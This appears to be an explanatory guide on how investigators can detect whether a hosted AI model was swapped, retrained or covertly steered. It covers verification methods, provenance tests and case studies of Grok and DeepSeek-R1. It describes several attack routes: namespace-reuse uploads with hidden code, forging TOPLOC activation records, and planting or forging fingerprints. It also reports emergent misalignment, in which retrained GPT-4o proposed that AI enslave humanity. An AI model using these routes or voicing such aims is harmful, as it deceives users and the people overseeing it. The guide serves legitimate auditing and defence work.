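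A one-token test can also report no change when there has been one. A request of "x" will not retrieve anything from a store of documents about the owner's products, so a change to those documents would probably go unnoticed. The same is true of a filter that acts only on certain subjects, or a routing rule that sends only medical questions to another model. The test can also miss changes that appear later in an answer. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would leave the first token unchanged.

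A check can also miss faults that affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them. At the worst point they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a B3IT check with 15 requests would have sent only two or three to a faulty server on average, and the change might not have crossed the threshold.

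When an alarm goes off, the investigator should repeat the full baseline within hours, because the provider may undo the change or make another one. The investigator should also save the provider's changelog and status page that day, and check whether other hosts of the same model changed at the same time.

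## Establishing which model is running and where it came from

When a service's answers have changed, the next step is to find out whether it still runs the same model. "The same model" can mean several things. With Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor's Composer 2 is based on, someone might claim that a file on their disk is the one Moonshot released, that a host used that file to produce an answer, or that Cursor trained Composer 2 from it. Comparing files can show that a download is genuine, but not that a host uses it. Knowing both would still not show what another company did with its copy.

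### Checking the file

A hash is the simplest way to check a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, called a hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a downloaded file's hash matches the one recorded at release, the file is identical to the one released.

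An investigator learns much less from differing hashes than from matching ones, because converting the weights to another format or splitting them into smaller files changes the hash even if the model still computes exactly the same thing. It is worth loading both versions and comparing their weight values before suspecting retraining. The vocabulary and chat template often come in separate files, so the record should include a hash for each too.

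If the original hash is kept on the same web page as the file, whoever takes over the page can replace both. A digital signature gives some protection. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list. But a company's buyer may acquire the private key too and could then validly sign a retrained model, so after a sale, a valid signature on a new file shows only that the current key holder approved it. A hash that an outsider saved and dated before the handover doesn't depend on who holds the key.

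Users can also pin a version by requesting one exact release instead of whatever currently has that name. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, stores each model as a Git repository, which gives every saved version its own identifier. Someone who requests a version by that identifier gets those files or an error. OpenAI's dated model names serve a similar purpose, but customers cannot hash the weights behind them, so they have to trust the company that the weights have not changed.

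### When a name passes to someone else

Downloading a model by name alone is risky because control of the name can change. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model at the old address.

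In one fictional example, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves its models to the Dentalligence account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old addresses, so programs that use them keep working. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model under the name of one of its old models. This breaks the redirection, and the same programs start downloading the attacker's model. Users see no interruption, so they have no obvious reason to investigate.

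Saraf and Balassiano also tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They registered abandoned account names and uploaded models containing hidden code. When they deployed these models on the two services, the code gave them access to the environment running each model. They told Google in February 2025, and the company now scans for such models every day.

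An investigator can check for this risk by requesting the old address. If it redirects to a different account and the old account no longer exists, someone else may be able to take its name. Pinning a version helps because an attacker's repository would not contain the pinned version.

### Linking an answer to the weights

Testing whether a host's outputs match those of the genuine model can expose some hosts that run something else, but a cooperative host can provide stronger evidence linking individual answers to the model's weights.

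A host can keep a record of its calculations so that others can check which model it ran, as Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) propose in *TOPLOC*, a method developed mainly at the company Prime Intellect. A model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces the logits. For every 32 tokens of an answer, the host saves the 128 largest activations from the last layer, compressed into 258 bytes. A verifier who has the weights then runs the prompt and the finished answer through their own copy of the model and compares the activations with the saved ones.

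Rounding affects the largest activations least, so unmodified copies of a model produce similar values for them even on different chips. When Ong and colleagues varied the hardware and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in rough size. TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 differ.

Ong and colleagues also tested hidden system prompts that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, or praise tacos. Each prompt caused at least 67 mismatches, so TOPLOC detected all three. Smaller changes were harder to detect. TOPLOC could only narrowly distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit precision, and the researchers expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a different model.

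Checking an answer is faster than writing it, because the verifier can process all the answer's tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on computers that its developers did not control, reports that TOPLOC checks ran up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. The verifiers could check a random sample and penalise bad results, so the computers' owners had a reason to be honest about every result.

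However, a dishonest host can forge the record. It could write an answer using the vitamin prompt, run the finished text through the model without that prompt, and submit the activations from this second run, which would match the verifier's. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *DiFR*. The activations show that the genuine model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

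### Fixing the random draw

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, makes this kind of forgery much harder by controlling the random draw. A computer generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Much of the software that runs models chooses a token by adding a random amount to each logit and picking the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed and has the weights can recreate those amounts and work out which token the host should have picked.

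If z_i is the logit of token i, g_i is its random amount and T is the temperature, the score for a token t that the host returned is

$$\delta(t)=\max_i\left(z_i+Tg_i\right)-\left(z_t+Tg_t\right)$$

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.8, the seed adds random amounts of 0.1 and 0.5, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so an honest host should return the second token, which scores 0. The first token would score 0.2. Rounding can reverse the order when two totals are almost equal, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens. When the host was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

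The customer should choose the seed. A host that chose it could try several and keep the answer it preferred.

Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit weights from the originals with an AUC above 0.999 using 300 tokens. Detecting a smaller change, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On one model, when the verifier allowed for different chips, the standard test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested changes in precision and settings but not retrained weights, so it is unclear how well the method would detect light fine-tuning.

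Without a fixed sampling seed, a verifier can still measure how improbable the answer is under the original model, on average. But in tests, a host running 4-bit weights could adjust its temperature until the average looked right, which made this simpler check little better than guessing. Token-DiFR, which uses a fixed seed, still detected the 4-bit weights.

The method works on ordinary answers only if the host accepts seeds from its customers and discloses how it draws tokens. At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so a verifier can test any host that serves an open model and allows that setting. But a dishonest host could use the genuine model only for requests at temperature 0.

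In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this version to check five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about half a million tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the original weights, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

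TOPLOC and Token-DiFR both require the verifier to have the weights. For a closed model, the verifier could be a third party that holds the pre-sale weights in escrow and uses Token-DiFR to check whether the new owner's service is still running them.

### Proof without sharing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof would let customers check a closed model themselves. The host publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a code that works much like a hash. With each answer, the host supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the seller published the commitment before a sale, customers could later confirm that the buyer had not replaced the weights.

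These proofs take an impractical amount of computation. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds to prove a single step of a Llama model with 13 billion weights. At one step per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Ong and colleagues instead list the 803 seconds as the time needed to check a proof, with another 986 seconds to produce it. A newer system needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

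Trusted hardware avoids most of this work. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the program they loaded. If independent experts have inspected the program and confirmed that it accepts only weights with a particular hash, the attestation is good evidence that those weights are running. The verifier does not need to have the weights or repeat the calculation. But the host has to use suitable chips and let others inspect its software, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. The inspection should also cover how the program handles the system prompt, since the new owner could change the prompt without changing the weights.

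| Method | What it can show | What the host must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Provide the file or its hash | The service may run something else |
| TOPLOC | The genuine model could have processed the text | Save and send activations | Another model or a hidden prompt may have written the text |
| Token-DiFR | The answer closely follows the expected weights, prompt and settings | Accept seeds and disclose how it draws tokens | Untested on retrained weights |
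| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced the answer | Generate a proof for each token | Far too slow for ordinary use |
| Trusted hardware | A genuine chip ran the inspected program | Use suitable chips and allow inspection | Depends on the chip's security |

### Testing whether one model came from another

A retrained model has different weights from its parent, so their hashes will not match. But fine-tuning usually leaves many of the parent's predictions unchanged. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use this overlap to look for a model's parent with only prompts and answers.

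To test whether one model was derived from another, an investigator can send both the same unfinished sentences, each five to twenty words long, and count how often their most likely next tokens match. Unrelated models also agree fairly often. Among the smaller pretrained models in one study, the average pair agreed on 33% of prompts, and two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, agreed on 64%. The investigator therefore needs control models that are similar to the suspected parent but known not to be the source of the model under investigation.

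If the model agrees with its suspected parent on a share μ of n prompts and with control i on a share μ_i, the test statistic is

$$z_i=\frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar{\mu}(1-\bar{\mu})/n}}$$

where the barred μ is the average of the two shares. A larger z gives a smaller p-value. The investigator concludes that the model came from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more than with every control.

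Suppose a licensee's model agrees with the suspected parent on 500 of 1,000 prompts, and the investigator compares it with three controls.

| Control | Agreement | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.0% | Below 0.0001 | 0.0167 |
| B | 45.8% | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| C | 46.0% | 0.037 | 0.05 |

The cut-offs come from the Holm–Bonferroni method, which corrects for running several tests. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 divided by three, the next below 0.05 divided by two, and the largest below 0.05. Control B's p-value is above its cut-off, so the investigator cannot conclude that the licensee used the suspected parent. If the shares stayed the same over 3,000 prompts, all three p-values would be below 0.001 and the result would be positive.

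This correction is stricter than necessary when there is only one suspect. A false positive occurs only if the suspect tests as more similar than a control that is really at least as similar, and an ordinary 5% cut-off already limits how often that happens. Some correction is needed if the investigator tests many possible parents.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections of models from Hugging Face without specifying a suspected parent. The first contained 100 fine-tuned versions of ten popular models with 1 to 4 billion weights. With 1,000 prompts, the method found 86% of the true parents, and 99% of its positive results were correct. On the second, a larger and more varied collection of smaller models, it found 68%, and 94% of its positive results were correct.

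Doubling the number of prompts raised the share the test found in the second collection to 77%, but the share of correct results fell to 92%. With more prompts, the test picks up weaker similarities, some of them unrelated to derivation, since models trained on similar data can also resemble each other. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree worked better, and 500 of these were about as useful as 3,000 ordinary prompts.

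A poor choice of controls did much more damage. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of the positive results were correct in the first collection and fewer than 10% in the second. Two models that specialise in medical text, for example, may agree because they share a subject, so the controls for a medical model should include other medical models.

When the researchers named a suspect in advance, almost every positive result was correct. But they chose the wrong suspects at random, so these were easier to rule out than the plausible suspects in a real dispute. The study also did not cover larger models or cases where a company deliberately disguises a model's origin.

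### Comparing the weights

An investigator who has both models' weights can look for more direct evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models began training from separate random weights.

The units in one layer of a model have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections gives a model that computes the same thing. If two models were trained independently, shuffled copies of one should resemble the other about as closely as the unshuffled version does. If one came from the other, their units will usually still be in the same order, so the unshuffled version will match much better. If it matches better than all of 999 shuffled copies, the p-value is one in 1,000.

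The paper tests 210 pairs drawn from 21 open models and correctly identifies every related pair. The tests still worked after one model had been heavily fine-tuned, and their p-values do not depend on what data either model trained on. Shared training data therefore cannot by itself make two models look related, as it can when comparing their answers.

These tests stop working if someone deliberately disguises the weights or changes the model's architecture. The paper offers another test for such cases, which can also identify the related parts of two models. This test does not give exact p-values, although its results behaved like p-values in the experiments.

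### Fingerprints and false claims

A developer can prepare for a dispute by planting a fingerprint in its model before release. For example, it might train the model to give a strange answer to a secret prompt. If another company's service later gives the same answer, the developer has reason to suspect that the company used its model. Nikolić and colleagues point out that planting a fingerprint requires changing the original training, which may make the model worse, and that ordinary fine-tuning can remove some fingerprints.

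Fingerprints like these can also be forged. Anyone who learns the secret prompt and answer can train an unrelated model to give the same answer, so that it looks like a copy. Someone who has taken a model can also plant a new fingerprint in it and claim to be the original developer. To guard against fingerprints planted later, the developer can give a third party a dated hash of its secret prompts and answers before release. The investigator should then test several of the prompts and check that unrelated models do not give the same answers. A prompt is much less useful in later disputes once the developer has revealed it.

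### How the Composer 2 question was settled

Composer 2's origin was established without a statistical test. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that references to Kimi led users to press Cursor for an explanation. Those references were useful leads but weak evidence, because an operator can give a model any name it likes.

The strongest evidence came from the companies themselves. Moonshot confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base for Cursor's model, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was "a miss", according to Dataconomy. In a dispute, a host like Fireworks could also provide valuable records, because it is neither the original developer nor the company accused of copying.

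Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, estimated that the base model accounted for about a quarter of all the computing power spent on the final model. The Decoder wrongly reported this as a share of pretraining alone. If his estimate is roughly right, a test that compares next tokens might have missed the connection, since heavy further training can remove much of the similarity between a model and its parent.

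Robinson also said this extra training was why Composer 2's benchmark results were "very different" from those of its base. Knowing a model's origin does not establish that its behaviour is unchanged. Perplexity made R1 1776 from DeepSeek-R1 specifically to change some of its answers. A lineage test may even give its clearest result after light retraining. If a new owner retrained a model on a few hundred examples about the owner's products, the model might still complete nearly every neutral sentence as its parent did but give customers different advice about what to buy.

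## Finding out which behaviours changed

An investigator may know that a shopping assistant's answers have changed and that its weights were derived from the old ones, but not whether it now favours its new owner. To find out, the investigator asks both versions the same questions and measures how much their answers differ on each subject. The choice of questions matters because a poor set can produce a large, real difference that people misread, as happened with GPT-4 in 2023.

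### The dispute over GPT-4

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, they asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that some headline writers then asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

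Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version was working out the answers and that only the default guess had changed.

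"Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does when given a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot while leaving capability much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a programming test in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?", which counted code as a success only if it ran exactly as the model returned it. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had begun to add ordinary text around its code, so its score fell, but the test did not measure whether the code itself was any worse.

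A workshop version of the study, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over Time*, used both primes and composites and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. If half the numbers are prime, a model that always answers "prime" scores 50%, so the March version, which scored 84%, seems to have done more than guess.

The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and removed any number with a factor below 30, so that the models could not take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The examples from Chen and colleagues include 16,450, which is even. A model that recognises easy composites and calls everything else prime would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

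Both teams found that the June version of GPT-4 often answered only yes or no when asked to think step by step, and the workshop version of the paper attributes part of the fall in accuracy to this. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4 responded very differently to these prompts. Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

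A test of commercial bias can go wrong in the same way. If every question is some form of "Is this retailer good value?", a new version of the model that agrees more readily with any suggestion will seem to favour the retailer. Half the questions should therefore suggest the opposite, as in "Is this retailer overpriced?"

### Choosing subjects and wording

The questions cover the same groups as the baseline: the new owner's interests, matched companies and everyday tasks. If the owner is a retailer, the first group should include questions about its returns policy and any lawsuits against it. The table adds reversed questions and shows what a shift in each group could mean.

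| Group | Example | What a shift could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's interests | "Which kettle should I buy for under £40?", where the owner sells one | The assistant favours its owner |
| The same subject, reversed | "What are the drawbacks of this kettle?", about the owner's kettle | If both answers are warmer, the assistant may favour its owner. If it merely agrees more with both, it may have become more compliant |
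| Matched control | The same two questions about an unrelated company's kettle | The assistant's general tone has changed |
| Unrelated tasks | A cover letter, a sum, a question about a medicine | The change has spread, or had another purpose |

Refusals need careful interpretation because most models refuse certain requests, whoever runs them. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1, separates "global censorship", which is broadly the same across models and companies, from "local censorship", which is specific to one model. It collects about 10,030 English prompts that R1 reliably refused or censored. An investigator can sort candidate questions in the same way by first putting them to several unrelated models. Refusals that appear only in the new version deserve a closer look, because those that nearly every model gives are weak evidence of the new owner's interests.

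The investigator should send identical prompts to both versions, with the same system prompt, temperature, length limit and language where the service allows it. If the operator's own system prompt may be part of the change, the investigator should leave it in place and hold constant only the settings a customer controls. Asking about each subject in several phrasings also helps, because a shift that appears with only one phrasing may be a quirk of that wording.

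### Scoring the answers

Whoever scores the answers should not know which version wrote them. Someone who expects the new owner to have introduced a bias may otherwise read it into an ambiguous sentence. A colleague can remove the names and dates, mix the old and new answers, and withhold the key until the scoring is finished. The scorer may still work out which version is which if one writes much longer answers or uses more tables.

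A precise rule such as "the answer names the retailer's product first" is easier to apply consistently than "the answer is biased". The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 test that sorted answers to political questions by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Such a test measures models at one time, so detecting a change requires applying the same rules to an earlier version too.

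Scorers' own opinions also affect the results. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers to 30 questions by models from eight companies. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left, but Republicans perceived a stronger slant. If mostly Democrats rated a model's old answers and mostly Republicans rated its new ones, the model would appear to have moved left even if it hadn't changed. The same mix of people should therefore score both versions.

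### Reporting the size of a change

A p-value alone does not show whether a change matters, so the report should give its size and a confidence interval. If the share of answers that recommend the retailer is p₀ in n₀ old answers and p₁ in n₁ new ones, the change and its approximate 95% interval are

$$(p_1-p_0)\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}$$

Suppose the share rises from 42% to 61%, with 100 answers from each version. The increase is 19 percentage points, with an interval from 5 to 33. On the matched question about an unrelated company, the share rises from 40% to 45%. Subtracting the second rise from the first, as Martin and McCrain did with television stations, leaves 14 points specific to the retailer. But the interval now runs from −5 to 33, because it includes the uncertainty in all four shares. With 400 answers in each group and the same shares, it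 would run from 4 to 24, which would be reasonable evidence of a shift towards the retailer on this question.

To make a general claim about the retailer, the investigator should calculate the shift for each of the 40 questions about it and base the interval on how much those 40 shifts vary. Even thousands of answers to one question do not show that the pattern extends to other questions.

A finding of no change should also state how often the behaviour could still be occurring. If none of n independent answers shows the behaviour, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 answers without it, the assistant could still be doing it about 1% of the time, and more often on questions that the testers didn't ask.

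### How a newspaper reconstructed Grok's shift

In 2025 The New York Times measured how the political answers of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had changed over several months. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the journalists used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. To recreate its earlier behaviour, they applied the system prompts that its developer, xAI, had used at various dates. *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* reports that xAI said in May that it would begin publishing these prompts, which makes this sort of work much easier.

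By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. These figures come from the Times article excerpted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A single left–right average would have hidden some of this movement, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

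The Decoder says that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which describes where its answers stood, whereas the Times passage describes how they moved. A model can move right and still be on the left, so it is best to report its position before and after the change as well as the difference.

The date of the comparison mattered too. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the answers had generally grown more conservative since May. But xAI's first update after Grok praised Hitler in early July moved the answers sharply left, and the company reversed that update a few days later. Someone who compared answers from May only with answers from those few days might have concluded that Grok was moving left.

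Users had already noticed some striking answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. WUSF (2025) recounts another case, in which Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates. Single answers like these might be atypical. The Times examined thousands of answers and asked its survey questions repeatedly, so its evidence for a general shift is much stronger.

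The reporters also tested a version for businesses that ran without xAI's editorial instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those from ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests that the system prompt was the main cause of the slant, provided that both products used the same weights.

xAI controlled Grok throughout, so this was a change by the existing controlling party and not the result of a handover. The same method would work after a sale if someone had kept the old prompts. It would recover only part of the old service, though. An old system prompt does not bring back earlier weights that the API no longer offers, or the filters and serving settings of the time. Nor does it restore what Grok could find when it searched for information. According to heise online, in early July Grok sometimes looked up Musk's own statements before it answered, and a search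 some weeks later could return different ones. The reconstruction is therefore good evidence of what the changes to the prompt did, and weaker evidence of exactly what a user saw on a given day.

*Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a way to monitor whether an operator is using secret prompts to steer a model's ideology. The method adapts an existing test that detects when someone is using another company's system prompt without permission.

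### Two companies retrain DeepSeek-R1

Researchers can study a real change of control by comparing DeepSeek-R1 with versions retrained by two American companies. Perplexity released R1 1776 and Microsoft later released MAI-DS-R1, both retrained from DeepSeek's published weights to answer questions that the original had avoided. The original weights are still public, so anyone with enough computing power can put new questions to all three models.

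The political restrictions also affected subjects that are not obviously political. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of a question about how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia. An investigator who asked only about Chinese politics would have missed this effect, which matters to people in finance.

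| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Remove Chinese Communist Party censorship | Answer blocked topics and reduce harmful answers |
| Maker's test of the intended change | Over 1,000 examples in several languages, scored by people and language models | 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, with quality scored by a language model |
| Share of blocked-topic prompts answered in Microsoft's test | 99.1% | 99.3% |
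| Maker's claim about reasoning | On a par with R1 | On a par with R1 |

In Microsoft's announcement, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues say that MAI-DS-R1 answered 2.2 times as many of the prompts as the original R1, which implies that R1 answered about 45% of them. R1 1776, the other retrained model, answered practically the same share as MAI-DS-R1, so counting refusals would not have distinguished the two. But Microsoft also had a language model score each response from 0 to 4 for how well it dealt with the question, and MAI-DS-R1's score was 1.3 times that of R1 1776. Hassan and colleagues think this was because R1 1776 often gave factual but formulaic answers that were less relevant.

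Microsoft also trained the model on 110,000 examples about safety and requests that a model should decline, in addition to about 350,000 examples on blocked topics. On 320 requests from a public test of harmful behaviour, MAI-DS-R1 produced less than half as much harmful content as either of the other models. It also declined to print the full lyrics of a Billy Joel song, citing copyright, while the other two attempted them. MAI-DS-R1 therefore refuses less than R1 on Chinese politics and more on some other subjects. A test that measured only the overall refusal rate could miss both changes if they cancelled out.

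The makers' claims deserve some caution because each company designed its own test and had a reason to want a good result. Perplexity reported that the retraining had not affected R1's core reasoning. However, Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, reports that R1 1776 had a "significant regression" on a set of mathematical problems in Chinese. Microsoft is a competitor, but the problems come from a public benchmark, so others can check the result. The card also mistakenly says that Microsoft's model "blocked" 99.3% of the samples, when the announcement says it answered them.

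Microsoft's results are now harder to check through a hosted service. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider has served the model since 12 December 2025. Anyone who cannot find another host has to run the 671-billion-parameter model themselves.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, independently tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. They used an automated search rather than a fixed list of questions. The search starts with a general subject, collects topics the model may refuse and uses each one to find others. To confirm a topic, they had the model write six requests about it and then try to answer them. They counted the topic as refused if the model refused at least half of the requests.

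Rager and colleagues first tried the search on Tulu 3, whose developers have published the topics they trained it to refuse. The search found more than 80% of those topics within 1,000 prompts. Realistic requests worked better than inserting each topic into a question such as "What do you think of…?", which missed refusals that depended on how the user asked.

At full precision, the smaller R1 1776 performed well, but storing its weights as 8-bit numbers made it again refuse subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. The model had passed Perplexity's fixed test. A host that quantises a licensed model in this way can truthfully deny having retrained it. A maker's test of the original files is therefore weak evidence about a compressed copy, and the investigator should test the copy that customers use.

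### Effects outside the intended subject

Retraining can also change behaviour not obviously connected to the training examples. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues published the latest version of their experiments in Nature in January 2026.

Researchers trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. For instance, when asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes proposed that AI should enslave humanity. Nature Asia reports that the effect appeared in several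 leading models and that nobody yet knows how it spreads between tasks.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar result from another team, which trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A bank that bought this model and tested only its financial advice would have missed much of the damage.

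A handful of unrelated questions may miss such effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, find that the misalignment is broad but much stronger on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity as it processed each question before any narrow training. The weak points may therefore depend on the model as well as on the new examples, so questions that reveal the problem in one retrained model might miss it in another.

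These experiments used deliberately harmful examples. A retailer training an assistant to mention its kettles more often would use much milder ones, and the experiments do not show that the assistant's medical advice would get worse. They do justify testing that advice, especially since a few hundred answers on unrelated subjects cost very little. Worse answers could also be a clue that someone retrained the model, although a new system prompt can have wide effects too.

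### Searching for differences nobody predicted

An investigator who scores answers only for expected changes can miss other changes, even with a broad set of questions. Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find whatever differs. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this that need only prompts and answers.

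They took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and obtained one answer to each from both versions. The first method then has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. Software replaces the names of the versions with a neutral label, turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar descriptions together.
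3. Gemini condenses each group into one statement that can be tested, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The software assigns the statement to the version that most of the descriptions in the group had named. It discards the group if that version accounts for less than 65% of them.

A language model can easily suggest a pattern that is not there, so the next stage checks each statement. Gemini, acting as a judge, is given a prompt with both answers and picks the one that shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither. It is not told which version the statement refers to, and the software randomly swaps the order of the answers in case Gemini favours the first. Gemini runs this check first on the original answers, to remove statements they do not support, and then on 500 new prompts.

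Kempf and colleagues report two figures for each statement:

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the behaviour appears}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the predicted version shows it more}}{\text{pairs in which the behaviour appears}}$$

Combining frequency and accuracy into a single score can give very different changes the same value. If the score is frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), a behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted version, scores 0.1. So does one that appears in every pair but in the predicted version only 55% of the time. The first might be a serious change on one subject, and the second might be a slight change in style.

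One test of the method compared a small Qwen model with a version retrained on risky financial advice. The method generated the statement that the retrained version "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This statement had a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs) and an accuracy of 100%, though with so few cases the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 80% to 100%. The method also detected that the retrained model's answers were much shorter, and a direct count confirmed that their average length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

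The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern in text. The investigator feeds both versions' answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for features that are active more often on one version's answers than on the other's. A language model then describes those features in words. Because the features belong to the third model, the investigator does not need access to either version's internals.

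The two methods were about equally good at predicting behaviour on new prompts, but they described that behaviour differently. Kempf and colleagues compared a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of its successor. The first method produced the description that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The feature-based method detected more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. Both were right, since the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The feature-based method also explicitly detected an increase in mathematical notation, and its statements about this pair were more accurate on average (72.3% compared with 63.4%).

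For most investigations after a handover, the first method is the more natural starting point, because a journalist or regulator needs a description of behaviour rather than a list of characters. It also works on stored answers, as long as the new version receives the same prompts. If the old version is gone, the investigator can set aside some of the stored answers to check the statements, because a pattern found with one set of prompts has to be tested on different ones.

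It would also be sensible to run the search on two batches of answers from the old version. Any differences it reports there come from chance or from the judge, so the number that survive checking shows how much to trust the real comparison. Kempf and colleagues found that the judge could be inconsistent. It marked one travel article with the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female reader, but not another with the same phrase. They recommend checking important findings by hand, and they do not consider these methods ready to serve as an audit on their own.

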